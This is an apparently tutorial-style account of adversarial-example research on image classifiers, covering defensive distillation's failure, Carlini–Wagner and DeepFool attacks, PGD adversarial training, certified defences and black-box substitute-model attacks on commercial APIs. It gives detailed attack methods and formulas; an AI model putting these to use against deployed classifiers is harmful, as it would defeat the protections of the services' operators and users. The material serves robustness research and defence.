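Two other measurements that seemed to confirm the result have less favourable explanations. At T = 100, the mean size of the gradients was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother network, but they used 32-bit arithmetic, which starts to lose precision just below 10⁻³⁸, so values this small could equally result from a numerical problem. The average share of pixels that JSMA changed in MNIST images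 also rose, from 1.55% to 14.08%. This is just under the attack's limit of 112 pixels, and hardly any attempts succeeded, so the figure probably reflects where the attack stopped instead of the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Papernot and colleagues argued that their defence would not start an arms race. They considered existing attacks approximately optimal against any model and did not see how an attacker who knew about the defence could adapt to it. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) added a test with FGSM. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, distillation at temperature T = 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 88.03% to less than 1.5%.

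### Why the older attacks failed

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number does not change which one is largest. A distilled network therefore classifies every image the same way at T = 100 and T = 1, and has the same adversarial examples at both temperatures. The last step of defensive distillation changes only the probabilities and their gradients.

A network has to learn logits about 100 times as large to produce confident probabilities after they are divided by 100. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of each image's logits and found that the average total rose from 5.8 in an ordinary network to 482 in one distilled at T = 100. Once the temperature returns to 1, these logits are no longer divided by 100. If they are 500, 300 and 100, the second class has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so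 the computer stores zero. The derivatives of the softmax also round to zero, so L-BFGS makes no progress and FGSM has no gradient sign to use.

The original JSMA experiments used the derivatives of the logits, but the later JSMA experiments on distilled networks used those of the probabilities, as their authors told Carlini and Wagner. The 0.45% success rate therefore came from a version of the attack whose derivatives had mostly vanished.

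The logit version avoids this problem, but Carlini and Wagner argue that it fails because it gives every non-target class equal weight. Suppose that brightening a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. If the other logits stay the same, the non-target total rises, so JSMA rejects the pixel. Yet if the least likely class's logit goes from −100 to −85, its probability is still practically zero. Carlini and Wagner say that distillation magnifies this flaw because it makes the logits larger.

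Larger logits cannot be the whole explanation. If every logit became 100 times as large, JSMA's derivatives would too, and every pixel pair's score would grow by a factor of 10,000. The signs of the derivatives and the ranking of the pairs would stay the same, so the attack would choose the same pixels. Distillation would have to change the logits relative to one another to make this version of the attack fail.

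Wiyatno and Xu tested JSMA on MNIST networks distilled at T = 100. The versions that use probabilities succeeded on 0.1% of images, while those that use logits succeeded on 98.7% to 100%. The standard logit version, which brightens pixels, changed an average of 37.1 pixels, fewer than the 52.0 it needed on a network distilled at T = 1. These attacks had no pixel limit and aimed at the easiest target class, so success was easier than in the 2015 test. Still, the original logit version of JSMA might have exposed the weakness of defensive distillation from the start.

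Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, needed only small changes to repair the version of JSMA that uses probabilities. They divided the logits by T before applying the softmax, which restored usable derivatives. They also replaced JSMA's product α · |β| with the difference α − β, and searched for one pixel at a time instead of a pair. With probabilities, β equals −α, so the new score is 2α, and the attack changes whichever pixel most increases the target's probability.

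On a distilled MNIST network, the modified JSMA reached the target class in 96.4% of attempts and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded in 86% of attempts and changed an average of 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner caution that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they designed the modifications for distilled networks. The results do show that JSMA's greedy search could defeat defensive distillation once the search had meaningful derivatives.

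The same division by T also repairs L-BFGS, but FGSM still failed on distilled networks after it. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### DeepFool's steps to the boundary

Meanwhile, attacks had become better at finding small perturbations. DeepFool, also from November 2015, is an untargeted minimum-norm attack. It treats the network as linear, finds the nearest boundary between two classes, and moves the image there.

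For a linear score f(x) = w · x + b whose sign determines the class, the shortest change that brings the score to zero is

r = −f(x) · w / |w|²,

where |w| is the Euclidean length of the weights. If the weights are 4, 2, −2 and 1, their length is 5. An input with a score of 1 is then 1/5 = 0.2 away from the boundary, and the shortest change is −0.16, −0.08, +0.08 and −0.04.

With more than two classes, DeepFool computes this distance for every wrong class by dividing the gap between its logit and the current class's by the length of the gap's gradient. The class with the second-highest logit is not always the closest. A class with a gap of 1 and a gradient of length 2 is 0.5 away, while a class with a gap of 2 and a gradient of length 10 is only 0.2 away.

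The boundaries of a real network are curved, so the image usually doesn't land exactly on one. DeepFool recomputes the gradients at the new point, takes another step, and repeats this until the class changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that it usually needed fewer than three steps.

On an MNIST network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 20% of the original image's length, compared with 25% for L-BFGS and 100% for FGSM. DeepFool took 110 milliseconds per image, far less than L-BFGS. On GoogLeNet, the average was 0.19% for DeepFool and 4.7% for FGSM. A version of DeepFool for the L-infinity distance, which FGSM limits, also found smaller perturbations than FGSM (0.10 against 0.26 on MNIST).

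Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warned that a crude attack can misrepresent a network's robustness. They trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM examples and measured its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. FGSM exaggerated the benefit and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected. However, DeepFool also depends on usable gradients, and according to Carlini and Wagner it fails on distilled networks for the same reason as L-BFGS.

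### The margin loss and the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack

In their longer paper, Carlini and Wagner returned to the method behind the L-BFGS attack, which balances the size of the perturbation against a loss, and tested different choices for each part. Their L2 attack solves

minimise |δ|² + c · f(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1,

where δ is the perturbation, |δ| is its Euclidean length and c is a positive constant. The function f is the margin loss:

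f(x′) = max(largest non-target logit − target logit, −κ).

The constant κ (kappa) is normally zero. If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the third class is the target, the loss is 5 − 1 = 4. It falls to zero when the target's logit equals the highest of the others, and the optimisation can then focus on making the perturbation smaller. The loss uses only the target's logit and the highest other logit, so it avoids JSMA's problem with irrelevant classes.

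Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses for their attack on MNIST. With random targets, the attack succeeded on every image when it used the margin loss, but on only 44% when the same margin was computed from probabilities. It also succeeded on every image with cross-entropy, the usual training loss, but the average distortion was 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the margin loss.

The difference arises because, on a straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, while its probability is nearly flat at first and then rises steeply. A loss based on the probability therefore needs a huge c to move the image at all, and this c is far too large once the slope steepens. For one such loss, the average gradient grew from 2⁻²⁰ at the original image to 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a factor of about 500,000. When c is too large, the search moves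 quickly towards the target class but does little to keep the perturbation small.

The attack also has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping the pixels after each step can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum over from earlier steps. Clipping inside the loss function creates flat regions, where a pixel beyond the limit has a zero derivative and never comes back. Carlini and Wagner instead give each pixel an unrestricted variable w and set

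x + δ = (tanh(w) + 1) / 2.

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel is always valid. A w of 0 gives a pixel of 0.5, and a w of 2 gives 0.98. This change of variables is one of the attack's best-known features, but the choice of loss mattered more. With the margin loss and random targets, the average distortion was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss.

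The last part of the attack is a binary search for the smallest c that works. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations than necessary. When comparing losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per image and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each. That is 200,000 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM. The attack can also run gradient descent from several random points near the image, in case one run gets stuck.

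The attack's perturbations are so small that rounding pixels to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file can undo them. Carlini and Wagner therefore rounded every result and, where necessary, adjusted individual pixels until the attack worked again. They calculated their success rates only from the rounded images, and say that earlier work had largely ignored rounding.

### Removing pixels instead of adding them

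Gradient descent cannot minimise the L0 distance directly, because the number of changed pixels jumps by whole steps. Carlini and Wagner use their L2 attack repeatedly instead:

1. Run the L2 attack on the available pixels, which at first means all of them.
2. Multiply each pixel's change by the derivative of the margin loss at the adversarial example, to estimate how much that pixel contributed.
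3. Return the least useful pixel to its original value and make it unavailable.
4. Repeat, starting from the previous solution, until the L2 attack fails. The last successful image is the result.

JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds them, while this attack starts by allowing every pixel to change and then rules pixels out. JSMA also fixes each pixel at full brightness as soon as it chooses it, whereas the L2 attack can readjust all the remaining pixels in every round. When Carlini and Wagner removed the pixel with the smallest change instead of using the estimate in the second step, the final images had 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

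The L-infinity version is difficult for a different reason: the distance depends only on the largest change to any pixel, so gradient descent oscillates between reducing the change to one pixel and reducing the change to another that has grown past it. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by a tenth whenever all the changes are below it.

### The new attacks on distilled networks

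All three attacks reached the target class on every image, with or without defensive distillation. With random targets, the average distances were:

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no protection. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the L2 and L-infinity distances nearly doubled. But a maximum change of 0.023 is only about six of the 255 brightness steps, which is far weaker protection than a reduction in attack success from 87.89% to 5.11% would suggest. On MNIST, they trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and average L2 distance, whereas JSMA's success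 rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose over the same range.

Carlini and Wagner then broke the defence a second time without using the distilled network's gradients. Setting κ above zero makes the L2 attack continue until the target's logit exceeds all the others by κ. The resulting high-confidence adversarial examples transfer better between networks. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data, the transfer rate approached 100% at κ = 20. Transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one needed a higher κ, but the rate reached 100% at κ = 40. They recommended that anyone proposing a defence test it against both a strong direct attack and high-confidence examples transferred from another network.

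Papernot and McDaniel, the defence's lead authors, accepted the result. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), they attributed the failure of the older attacks to gradient masking, meaning that the defence had spoiled the gradients without removing the errors. They proposed a new version that keeps the temperature at 1 and adds an outlier class for suspicious inputs. The first network classifies each training image many times with some of its units randomly switched off. The more its logits vary, the more probability the second network learns to give to the outlier class.

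On MNIST, this version correctly classified or flagged a large share of FGSM and JSMA examples with an L2 distance below 4. Transfer attacks did about as well as direct ones, which suggests less gradient masking. Accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 98.41% to 97.28%, and an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's still succeeded at some settings. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary.

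### How far JSMA was from the best sparse attack

Carlini and Wagner also compared the L0 attacks on ordinary networks, without limiting the number of changed pixels. The MNIST averages were:

| Attack | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| JSMA with probabilities | 17 | 45 | 100 |
| JSMA with logits | 20 | 56 | 180 |

JSMA's success rate never fell below 98%, but it changed about three times as many pixels as necessary. For the hardest targets, the version using logits changed an average of 180 pixels, well above the 112 allowed in 2015, and people often misread digits with that many changes. On CIFAR-10 with random targets, the new attack changed an average of 13 pixels, compared with 58 for JSMA with logits and 110 for JSMA with probabilities.

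When JSMA started from a black image, some of its results looked like the target digit. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their new attack, and none of the results were recognisable as digits. The network could predict the target class without those shapes, so they probably had more to do with how JSMA chooses pixels.

These results show that JSMA changed far more inputs than necessary, but not why. The two attacks differ in their loss, in whether they add pixels to the set they change or remove them from it, and in whether they can revise earlier changes, and Carlini and Wagner did not test these differences separately. Part of the gap comes from flaws in the saliency score that later versions of JSMA reduced. In an untargeted test by Combey and colleagues on 1,000 images of traffic signs, the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack changed 13.6 inputs on average and succeeded on 97.8% of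 images. A version of JSMA that combined Combey and colleagues' probability weights with Wiyatno and Xu's maximal search changed 15.5 and succeeded on 99.4%.

JSMA also remained faster, although by how much is disputed. Carlini and Wagner describe their L0 attack as 2 to 10 times slower than their own optimised JSMA. In Combey and colleagues' test on traffic signs, the L0 attack took three days and the improved JSMA took under two hours. For one CIFAR-10 image and all nine targets, they measured about an hour and a half for the L0 attack and 100 seconds for JSMA.

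### The missing test on ImageNet

Carlini and Wagner attacked an ImageNet network, Inception v3, that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 inputs. At every step, JSMA searches all pairs of inputs, which takes about 2³⁶ (70 billion) operations on this network. Carlini and Wagner considered this impossible to run and scored JSMA as failing on every image. Their own L0 attack always succeeded, changing an average of 48 pixels in the untargeted case, 410 (less than 0.5% of the image) for a random target and 5,200 for the class to which the network gave the lowest probability.

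JSMA's score of 0% on ImageNet is therefore a judgement about how much computation it needs, not an experimental result. Carlini and Wagner say that JSMA's success rate "falls off dramatically" without the search over pairs, but they give no figures. Their repaired version from a month earlier had searched one pixel at a time on MNIST without loss of accuracy. On an ImageNet photograph, that search would compare 268,203 inputs per step instead of billions of pairs, and it would need the gradient of only the target class's probability instead of derivatives for all 1,000 classes. Carlini and Wagner reported no ImageNet results for this version, so their comparison rules out the pair search on large photographs but doesn't establish how well a saliency map could choose the pixels.

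## Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats FGSM in small steps, keeping the result within a fixed distance of the original image. It computes more gradients per image than FGSM, which computes one, but fewer than the 200,000 that the Carlini–Wagner attack can compute. PGD became the standard attack for both testing networks and adversarial training.

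### The basic iterative method

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the direct forerunner of PGD. Their basic iterative method starts at the original image x and repeats

xₙ₊₁ = Clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₙ, y))),

where α is the step size. The clipping returns any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to that limit, and also keeps it within the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one of the 255 brightness steps at a time, and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. With ε = 16, this gives 20 steps, so a pixel can reach its limit even if the gradient changes sign once or twice on the way.

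They also described a targeted version, which aims at the class the network considers least likely and was far stronger on ImageNet. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that an ordinary Inception v3 network classified 78.3% of unaltered images correctly, 25.9% after the untargeted attack with ε = 16, and 0.7% after the targeted one. The untargeted attack has the easier goal, so it should have done at least as well. Its poor result shows that taking more steps doesn't guarantee a strong attack.

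### Random start, signed step, projection

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recognised the basic iterative method as a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard algorithm for optimisation under constraints. Their version starts at a random point within the allowed distance, then alternates between a signed gradient step and a projection, which moves the image to the nearest allowed point. For the L-infinity distance, the projection is the same clipping that the basic iterative method uses. The attacker can run PGD from several random points and keep the most damaging result.

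A small example shows why several steps can beat one. Suppose a network has two inputs, both at 0.5, and that changing them by δ₁ and δ₂ raises the loss by

3δ₁ + δ₂ − 20δ₁δ₂.

The derivatives are 3 − 20δ₂ and 1 − 20δ₁. At the original input they are 3 and 1, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 raises both inputs by 0.1, and the loss rises by 0.2. PGD with a step size of 0.06 might proceed as follows:

| Stage | Derivatives | δ after the step | δ after projection | Rise in loss |
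|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | – | – | (0.02, −0.03) | 0.042 |
| Step 1 | (3.6, 0.6) | (0.08, 0.03) | (0.08, 0.03) | 0.222 |
| Step 2 | (2.4, −0.6) | (0.14, −0.03) | (0.10, −0.03) | 0.330 |

After the first step, the derivative for the second input becomes negative, so PGD switches to decreasing that input. Two more steps reach (0.10, −0.10), where the loss has risen by 0.4, the largest increase possible within the limit.

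### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues combined attack and defence in one objective:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where L stands for the loss and S for the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the perturbation that hurts the current network most. The outer minimum is the defender's, which is to find weights that keep even this worst loss low. If the worst loss is small for an image, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on it.

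PGD only approximates the inner maximum. One step of adversarial training with PGD works like this:

1. Take a batch of training images x with their correct labels y.
2. For each image, choose a random perturbation δ with every entry between −ε and ε.
3. Replace δ with δ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x + δ, y)), taking the gradient with respect to δ, and clip it to the allowed range. Do this N times.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights, and update the weights to reduce that loss.

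The network trains only on the altered images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had given half the weight to unaltered ones. With an N-step attack, each update needs N + 1 gradient computations instead of the one needed in ordinary training, which is why adversarial training takes so much computation.

The fourth step treats δ as fixed, even though the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions when the inner maximum is exact, because the gradient there also gives a direction that reduces the outer loss. Neither condition holds in practice, because real networks contain non-smooth components, such as rectified linear units, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

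### Evidence that PGD finds strong attacks

The loss of a deep network has many local maxima around each image, so PGD could easily stop at a poor one. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. For each image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees, so the attacks had found many separate maxima of almost the same height.

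From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to any attack that uses only gradients. The experiment supports the conjecture only indirectly, because repeating one search many times can't reveal a maximum that the search always misses. They acknowledged that higher isolated maxima might exist, but argued that other gradient attacks would also struggle to find them.

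Robustness also required larger networks. A robust classifier has to separate the boxes of allowed perturbations around the training images, not just the images themselves, which can require a much more complicated boundary. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a tiny convolutional network and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn the digits by ordinary training, but under PGD training they predicted the same class for every image. As the networks grew, the loss on adversarial examples fell.

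Their best networks, now of historical interest, had these accuracies:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| PGD transferred from another copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The strongest attack used 100 steps and 20 random starts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. An MNIST network with ordinary training had 6.4% accuracy against FGSM alone. On CIFAR-10, FGSM would have overstated robust accuracy by ten percentage points. Mądry and colleagues gave a more striking example of overstatement. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70% accuracy against FGSM at ε = 0.7, but an attacker allowed to change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey.

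### Why training on FGSM examples fails

Before PGD training, Kurakin and colleagues had tried to bring adversarial training to ImageNet with one-step attacks. They replaced half of each training batch with adversarial examples and chose the perturbation size ε at random for each image, because networks trained with a single ε resisted only perturbations of that size. In their main experiment, the examples came from a one-step attack aimed at the least likely class.

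Accuracy against that same attack with ε = 16 rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by 0.8 percentage points. Accuracy against the iterative version rose only from 0.7% to 1.5%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples but saw no benefit, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network with FGSM, it classified FGSM examples much more accurately than unaltered images. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient and then changes the image in a simple, predictable way, so the network could learn to recognise the pattern and infer the label from it. They called this label leaking. It disappeared when the attack didn't use the correct label or took many steps. They also found it in the MNIST network from 2014, which got 79 of the 10,000 test digits right only because of leaked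 labels, too few to notice among all the errors.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) described another failure, catastrophic overfitting, in *Fast is better than free*. In catastrophic overfitting, a network's accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to zero during FGSM training, even on the training images. Accuracy on unaltered images stays high, so a developer who doesn't run a stronger attack may not notice.

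Their explanation is that FGSM moves almost every pixel by exactly ε, so the network trains only on the corners of the box of allowed perturbations and can learn to resist these while remaining vulnerable inside the box. "Free" adversarial training, a faster method by Shafahi and colleagues, also uses single steps but does resist PGD. It trains several times in a row on each batch, each time using one backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. The perturbation carries over from one batch to the next, so it never starts at zero after the first step. Wong and colleagues suspected that this nonzero start mattered more than the rest of the method, so they added only a random start to FGSM.

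They trained CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts:

| Training attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| The same, with a step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| The same, with a step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

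A step of 16/255 moves a pixel to the edge of the allowed range from any starting point, so the training examples end up in the corners again. The collapse in the fourth row therefore fits the explanation.

Wong and colleagues trained a network to 45% robust accuracy in about six minutes on one graphics card. Mądry and colleagues' original code took almost 83 hours on the same card. Most of the speedup came from techniques borrowed from a competition in fast training, including lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. With these techniques, PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes. Switching to FGSM sped up training by a further factor of less than three, and PGD training produced a more robust network when it ran for about 69 minutes.

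Wong and colleagues checked the result on small MNIST networks with an exact verification method, which searches all allowed perturbations instead of relying on an attack. They proved that 96.8% of test digits were safe at ε = 0.1 after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

A random start reduces the risk of collapse but doesn't remove it. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested larger CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. At ε = 16/255, FGSM training with a random start produced 69.2% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% robust accuracy, while a newer single-step method reached 25.9% robust accuracy. The problem persists in late 2026. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapses in half of its runs at ε = 8/255. With an added safeguard,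 none of four runs collapsed, and a small network reached 50.45% accuracy against AutoAttack. Multi-step training with averaged weights still did better, but required several times as much computation.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

PGD training has its own, milder overfitting problem. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a network whose robust accuracy on test images peaks just after the first learning-rate cut, then falls as training continues. One remedy is more training data, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers use image generators to make millions more.

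Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much this helps. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images from generators of different quality. They then fitted the loss with the formula

L = A / N^α + B′ / D^β + E′,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The other letters are fitted constants, and α here is an exponent, not a step size. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E′ is the loss that remains however large both become. Better synthetic images lower E′ and change B′, so image quality affects both the limit and the benefit of additional data.

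The fit showed that earlier record-setting networks were too large for their datasets. Using as much computation as the previous record-holder, which had 267 million weights, a network with 79 million reached 71.59% accuracy against AutoAttack, about one percentage point higher. Bartoldson and colleagues' largest run used 500 million training samples, with seven synthetic images for every real one, and reached 73.71% against AutoAttack and 93.68% on unaltered images.

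The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed. These predictions extrapolate far beyond experiments with one family of networks on one dataset, so the exact figures deserve little confidence. It is safer to conclude that larger runs of the same kind would improve robustness very slowly.

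Bartoldson and colleagues then had three members of their team classify the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their best network. If people would classify all the remaining test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. With additional answers from GPT-4, the team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed their original class. Some had become ambiguous, while others looked like a different class to most of the people as well as to the network. Such images aren't adversarial examples in the usual sense, since a person would also get them wrong. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%. The three team members are a small and unrepresentative sample, but the result shows that a change of 8/255 can change what people see in a CIFAR-10 image when the attacked network is robust.

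A later study, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), cites the same plateau near 90%. The best results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, remain well below it. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists these as the leading entries:

| Dataset and L-infinity limit | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% |
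| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% |

CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but fall into 100 classes. The leaderboard's newest entry dates from 2024, so better models may exist elsewhere. The rise on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% in 2017 is large, especially since AutoAttack is a harder test than the original PGD attack. Still, an attacker can fool the best listed network on about a quarter of the test images with changes that are usually hard to see.

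Training against stronger attacks also clearly reduces networks' accuracy on ordinary images, although adversarial training had slightly improved accuracy on unaltered digits in 2014. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network could reach 95.2% accuracy on ordinary images with ordinary training, but only 87.3% with PGD training. Bunzel measured this gap for 186 robust models. On ImageNet, they were on average 17.9 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model and 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models with the same architecture. The second comparison is fairer because the first also reflects differences in design. On CIFAR-10 with the L-infinity limit, the corresponding gaps were 12.0 and 7.6 points, although many of the architecture matches were only approximate.

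Adversarial training makes a network's predictions stable near the test images, but doesn't necessarily make the network categorize images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' classes. Each of the four networks agreed with people about half the time on the pictures generated to make it disagree with another. The average had to be about half, because exactly one network in each pair can agree with any given answer. A more informative result is that 17 other robust networks, which weren't used to make the pictures, agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

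### Randomised smoothing

Robust accuracy measured by an attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. If an attack fools the model on a quarter of the test images, the model is robust on at most three quarters, and a better attack may fool it on more. A certified defence instead proves that no perturbation within a certain distance can change the prediction. The share of test images that are correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

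Exact verification works only for fairly small networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this limit by treating the network as a black box and making a new classifier out of it. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the network on every noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

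R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common class, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve: it is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 1.28 for 0.9 and −1.28 for 0.1.

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. If the network is more consistent, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the radius grows to 1.16.

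The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. Cohen and colleagues found that the network whose top class would lose the most votes after a given shift is a linear classifier with its boundary perpendicular to the shift. In the two-class case, the top class's probability for this classifier falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − |δ| / σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into probabilities. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, a shift of 0.5 lowers it from 0.9 to 0.61, which is still a majority. Because this worst case exists, nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

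In practice, the defender has to estimate the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Classifying an image also takes many runs of the network. More noise allows larger certificates but makes the images harder to recognise, as Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results from 2019 show:

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
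|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are much smaller than they may seem next to the L-infinity limits used in adversarial training. Changing all 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet picture by 4/255 gives an L2 distance of about 6.1. If every input changes by the same amount, a certificate of radius 0.5 covers changes of only up to about a third of one brightness step. The 49% here and the 62.12% on RobustBench therefore measure protection against very different attackers.

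Another certified approach restricts the network itself. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the output can never move further than the input does. With L2 distances, the difference between two logits can then change by at most √2 times the size of the perturbation, so a margin of 1 guarantees the prediction within a distance of about 0.71. This certificate needs only one run of the network and no random sampling. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports a certified accuracy of 78.1% on CIFAR-10 for the best network of this type, trained with a million additional synthetic images. Researchers usually certify these networks for small L2 distances, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard's 75.28% for L-infinity changes of 8/255. The study also found that each doubling of the training set improved performance less than the one before.

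## Attacks on commercial classifiers without access to their gradients

Nearly all the attacks described so far need the model's gradients, which companies that sell image recognition don't share. They run their models on their own servers, and customers send images through an API (an interface for other programs) that returns labels and sometimes scores. An attacker can train a similar model and transfer adversarial examples from it, or can send the target model many slightly different images and use the results to find one it misclassifies. Researchers had tried both approaches on commercial services by 2018.

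### Training a substitute model

Szegedy and colleagues had shown in 2013 that adversarial examples transfer between networks, but each of their networks learned from tens of thousands of labelled images. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, started with only a hundred or so, because they used the target itself to label more. Their attacker doesn't know the target's architecture, weights or training data, and sees only the label that it gives each image. The attack trains a local network, called a substitute, to imitate the target:

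1. Collect a small set of images, such as ten of each digit.
2. Choose a network architecture that suits the task.
3. Send the images to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the substitute on the labelled images.
5. Make a new image from each existing one and add it to the set.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several times.
7. Attack the substitute with a white-box method and send the results to the target.

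The fifth step computes each new image as

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_c(x)),

where c is the class that the target gave x, F_c is the substitute's output for that class, and λ (lambda) is a step size, usually 0.1. These derivatives are one row of the Jacobian that JSMA uses, but the attacker keeps only their signs and moves every pixel, as in FGSM. The Jacobian helps to choose which images to ask the target about, not which pixels to change. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that the substitute needs more examples in the directions where its output changes fastest. When they used random noise to choose the new images, the substitutes failed to learn.

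The substitute's training set doubles in every round, so the number of queries grows quickly. Papernot and colleagues reduced it by generating new images from only 400 randomly chosen ones per round after the third. Ten rounds starting from 100 images then took 3,600 queries instead of 102,400. They also periodically switched the sign of the step size λ, which made the substitute agree with the target more often.

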